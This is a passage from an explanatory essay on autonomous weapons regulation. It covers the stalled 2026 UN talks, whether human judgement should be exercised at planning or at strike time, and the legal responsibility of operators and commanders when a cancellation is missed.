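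The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not produce binding rules. Countries agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord, as Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. The experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. A month before the conference, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, but the convention decides by consensus, so a majority of any size is not enough. For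 now, operators' duties depend on existing law and their armed forces' orders.

### Judgement before the attack or during it?

The argument about wording reflects a disagreement about when people should exercise their judgement. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reports in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that one question raised in the talks was whether human control can be indirect in some situations, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target".

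Some proposals rely on a person who can still intervene during the attack. ARI's five-second minimum, for example, would give an operator time to decide just before each engagement. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots makes a broader demand for meaningful human control. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be properly accountable without such control, and that users need a working understanding of the system to have it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* mentions a delegation that wanted to prohibit any system that does not allow meaningful control.

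Deveraux thinks the debate concentrates too much on the last moments of a strike. People design the weapon, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it, so in his view they are always in control. He quotes the Air Force officer Joseph Chapa, who says that talk of humans in or out of the loop "muddles more than it clarifies" because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it.

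Deveraux proposes a policy on use with four parts. The armed forces would train and certify everyone who plans for or employs these weapons. A commander would have authority to launch once a certified staff had planned a lawful attack, much as with other destructive munitions. The policy would restrict the types of targets and situations, and planners would have to use a checklist to add further limits for each mission. Commanders would be accountable for unintended attacks. Deveraux treats defence against incoming missiles separately, as teamwork between people and machines.

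Good evidence supports moving as much judgement as possible to the planning stage. Planners usually have more time than an operator facing a countdown, and they can consult lawyers and no-strike lists. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had about a minute to decide and a misleading display. A policy that relies on such operators to correct poor planning is likely to fail when they are busy.

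But planners can't account for a restriction that doesn't exist yet. The plan to bomb the depot with Aircraft 3 may have been careful and lawful until families took shelter there. This problem gets worse as the time between the last human decision and the strike increases. Suppose headquarters cancels targets at random at a rate of 5% an hour. The chance that a target is cancelled before it is hit is then less than one in a thousand for a shell that lands one minute after the order to fire, but nearly 10% for an aircraft that strikes two hours after launch.

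Deveraux's comparison with other munitions therefore works well for weapons that strike within minutes but poorly for those that fly or wait for hours. A mission plan could shorten the gap between permission and attack by letting permission expire after 20 minutes unless someone renews it. At the same rate of cancellation, the risk would fall to under 2% for each 20-minute period. But if an operator with many vehicles has to renew permission, the renewals will add to the queue of tasks, and the operator may start to approve them out of habit. Sending cancellations directly to software that can block the attack would avoid this, as long as the aircraft stays in contact.

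### Who is responsible when an overloaded operator misses a restriction?

If the operator of Aircraft 3 misses the cancellation and the bomb kills the families in the depot, nobody can shift the responsibility to the software. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* describes an earlier summary of the UN talks. In that earlier summary, the duties under humanitarian law belong to states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and operators and commanders must apply the law through a responsible chain of command.

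The state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its armed forces, even if no individual has committed a crime. A court would generally need proof of intent or knowledge to convict an operator of a war crime, and an operator who never saw the message probably had neither. Superiors could still discipline the operator for disobeying an order or neglecting a duty, though an impossible workload would be a strong defence. After the attack on Kunduz, the US military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people but brought no criminal charges.

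The commander may bear more of the blame than the operator, because the commander decided how many aircraft one person would supervise. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires forces to take feasible precautions and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. In the depot case, this was apparent to headquarters at 12:14, but the operator did not get the message until 12:17. A commander who knew about such delays, or knew that operators could not keep up, would struggle to argue that the precautions were adequate. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, but US forces also have a duty to take feasible precautions.

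If headquarters had cancelled the depot as a target only because another formation was going to bomb it, the attack would probably have been lawful, and any penalty would be a matter of military discipline.

Douer and Meyer's model shows that assigning responsibility to a person does not give that person much influence over the outcome. Deveraux focuses on commanders and wants fixed procedures for reporting and investigating unintended attacks. He suggests a database of mishaps similar to the one the US military uses for aviation safety. If it also recorded how many vehicles each operator was supervising and how often operators stopped a prohibited attack in time, researchers could use data from real operators to compare error rates at different workloads.
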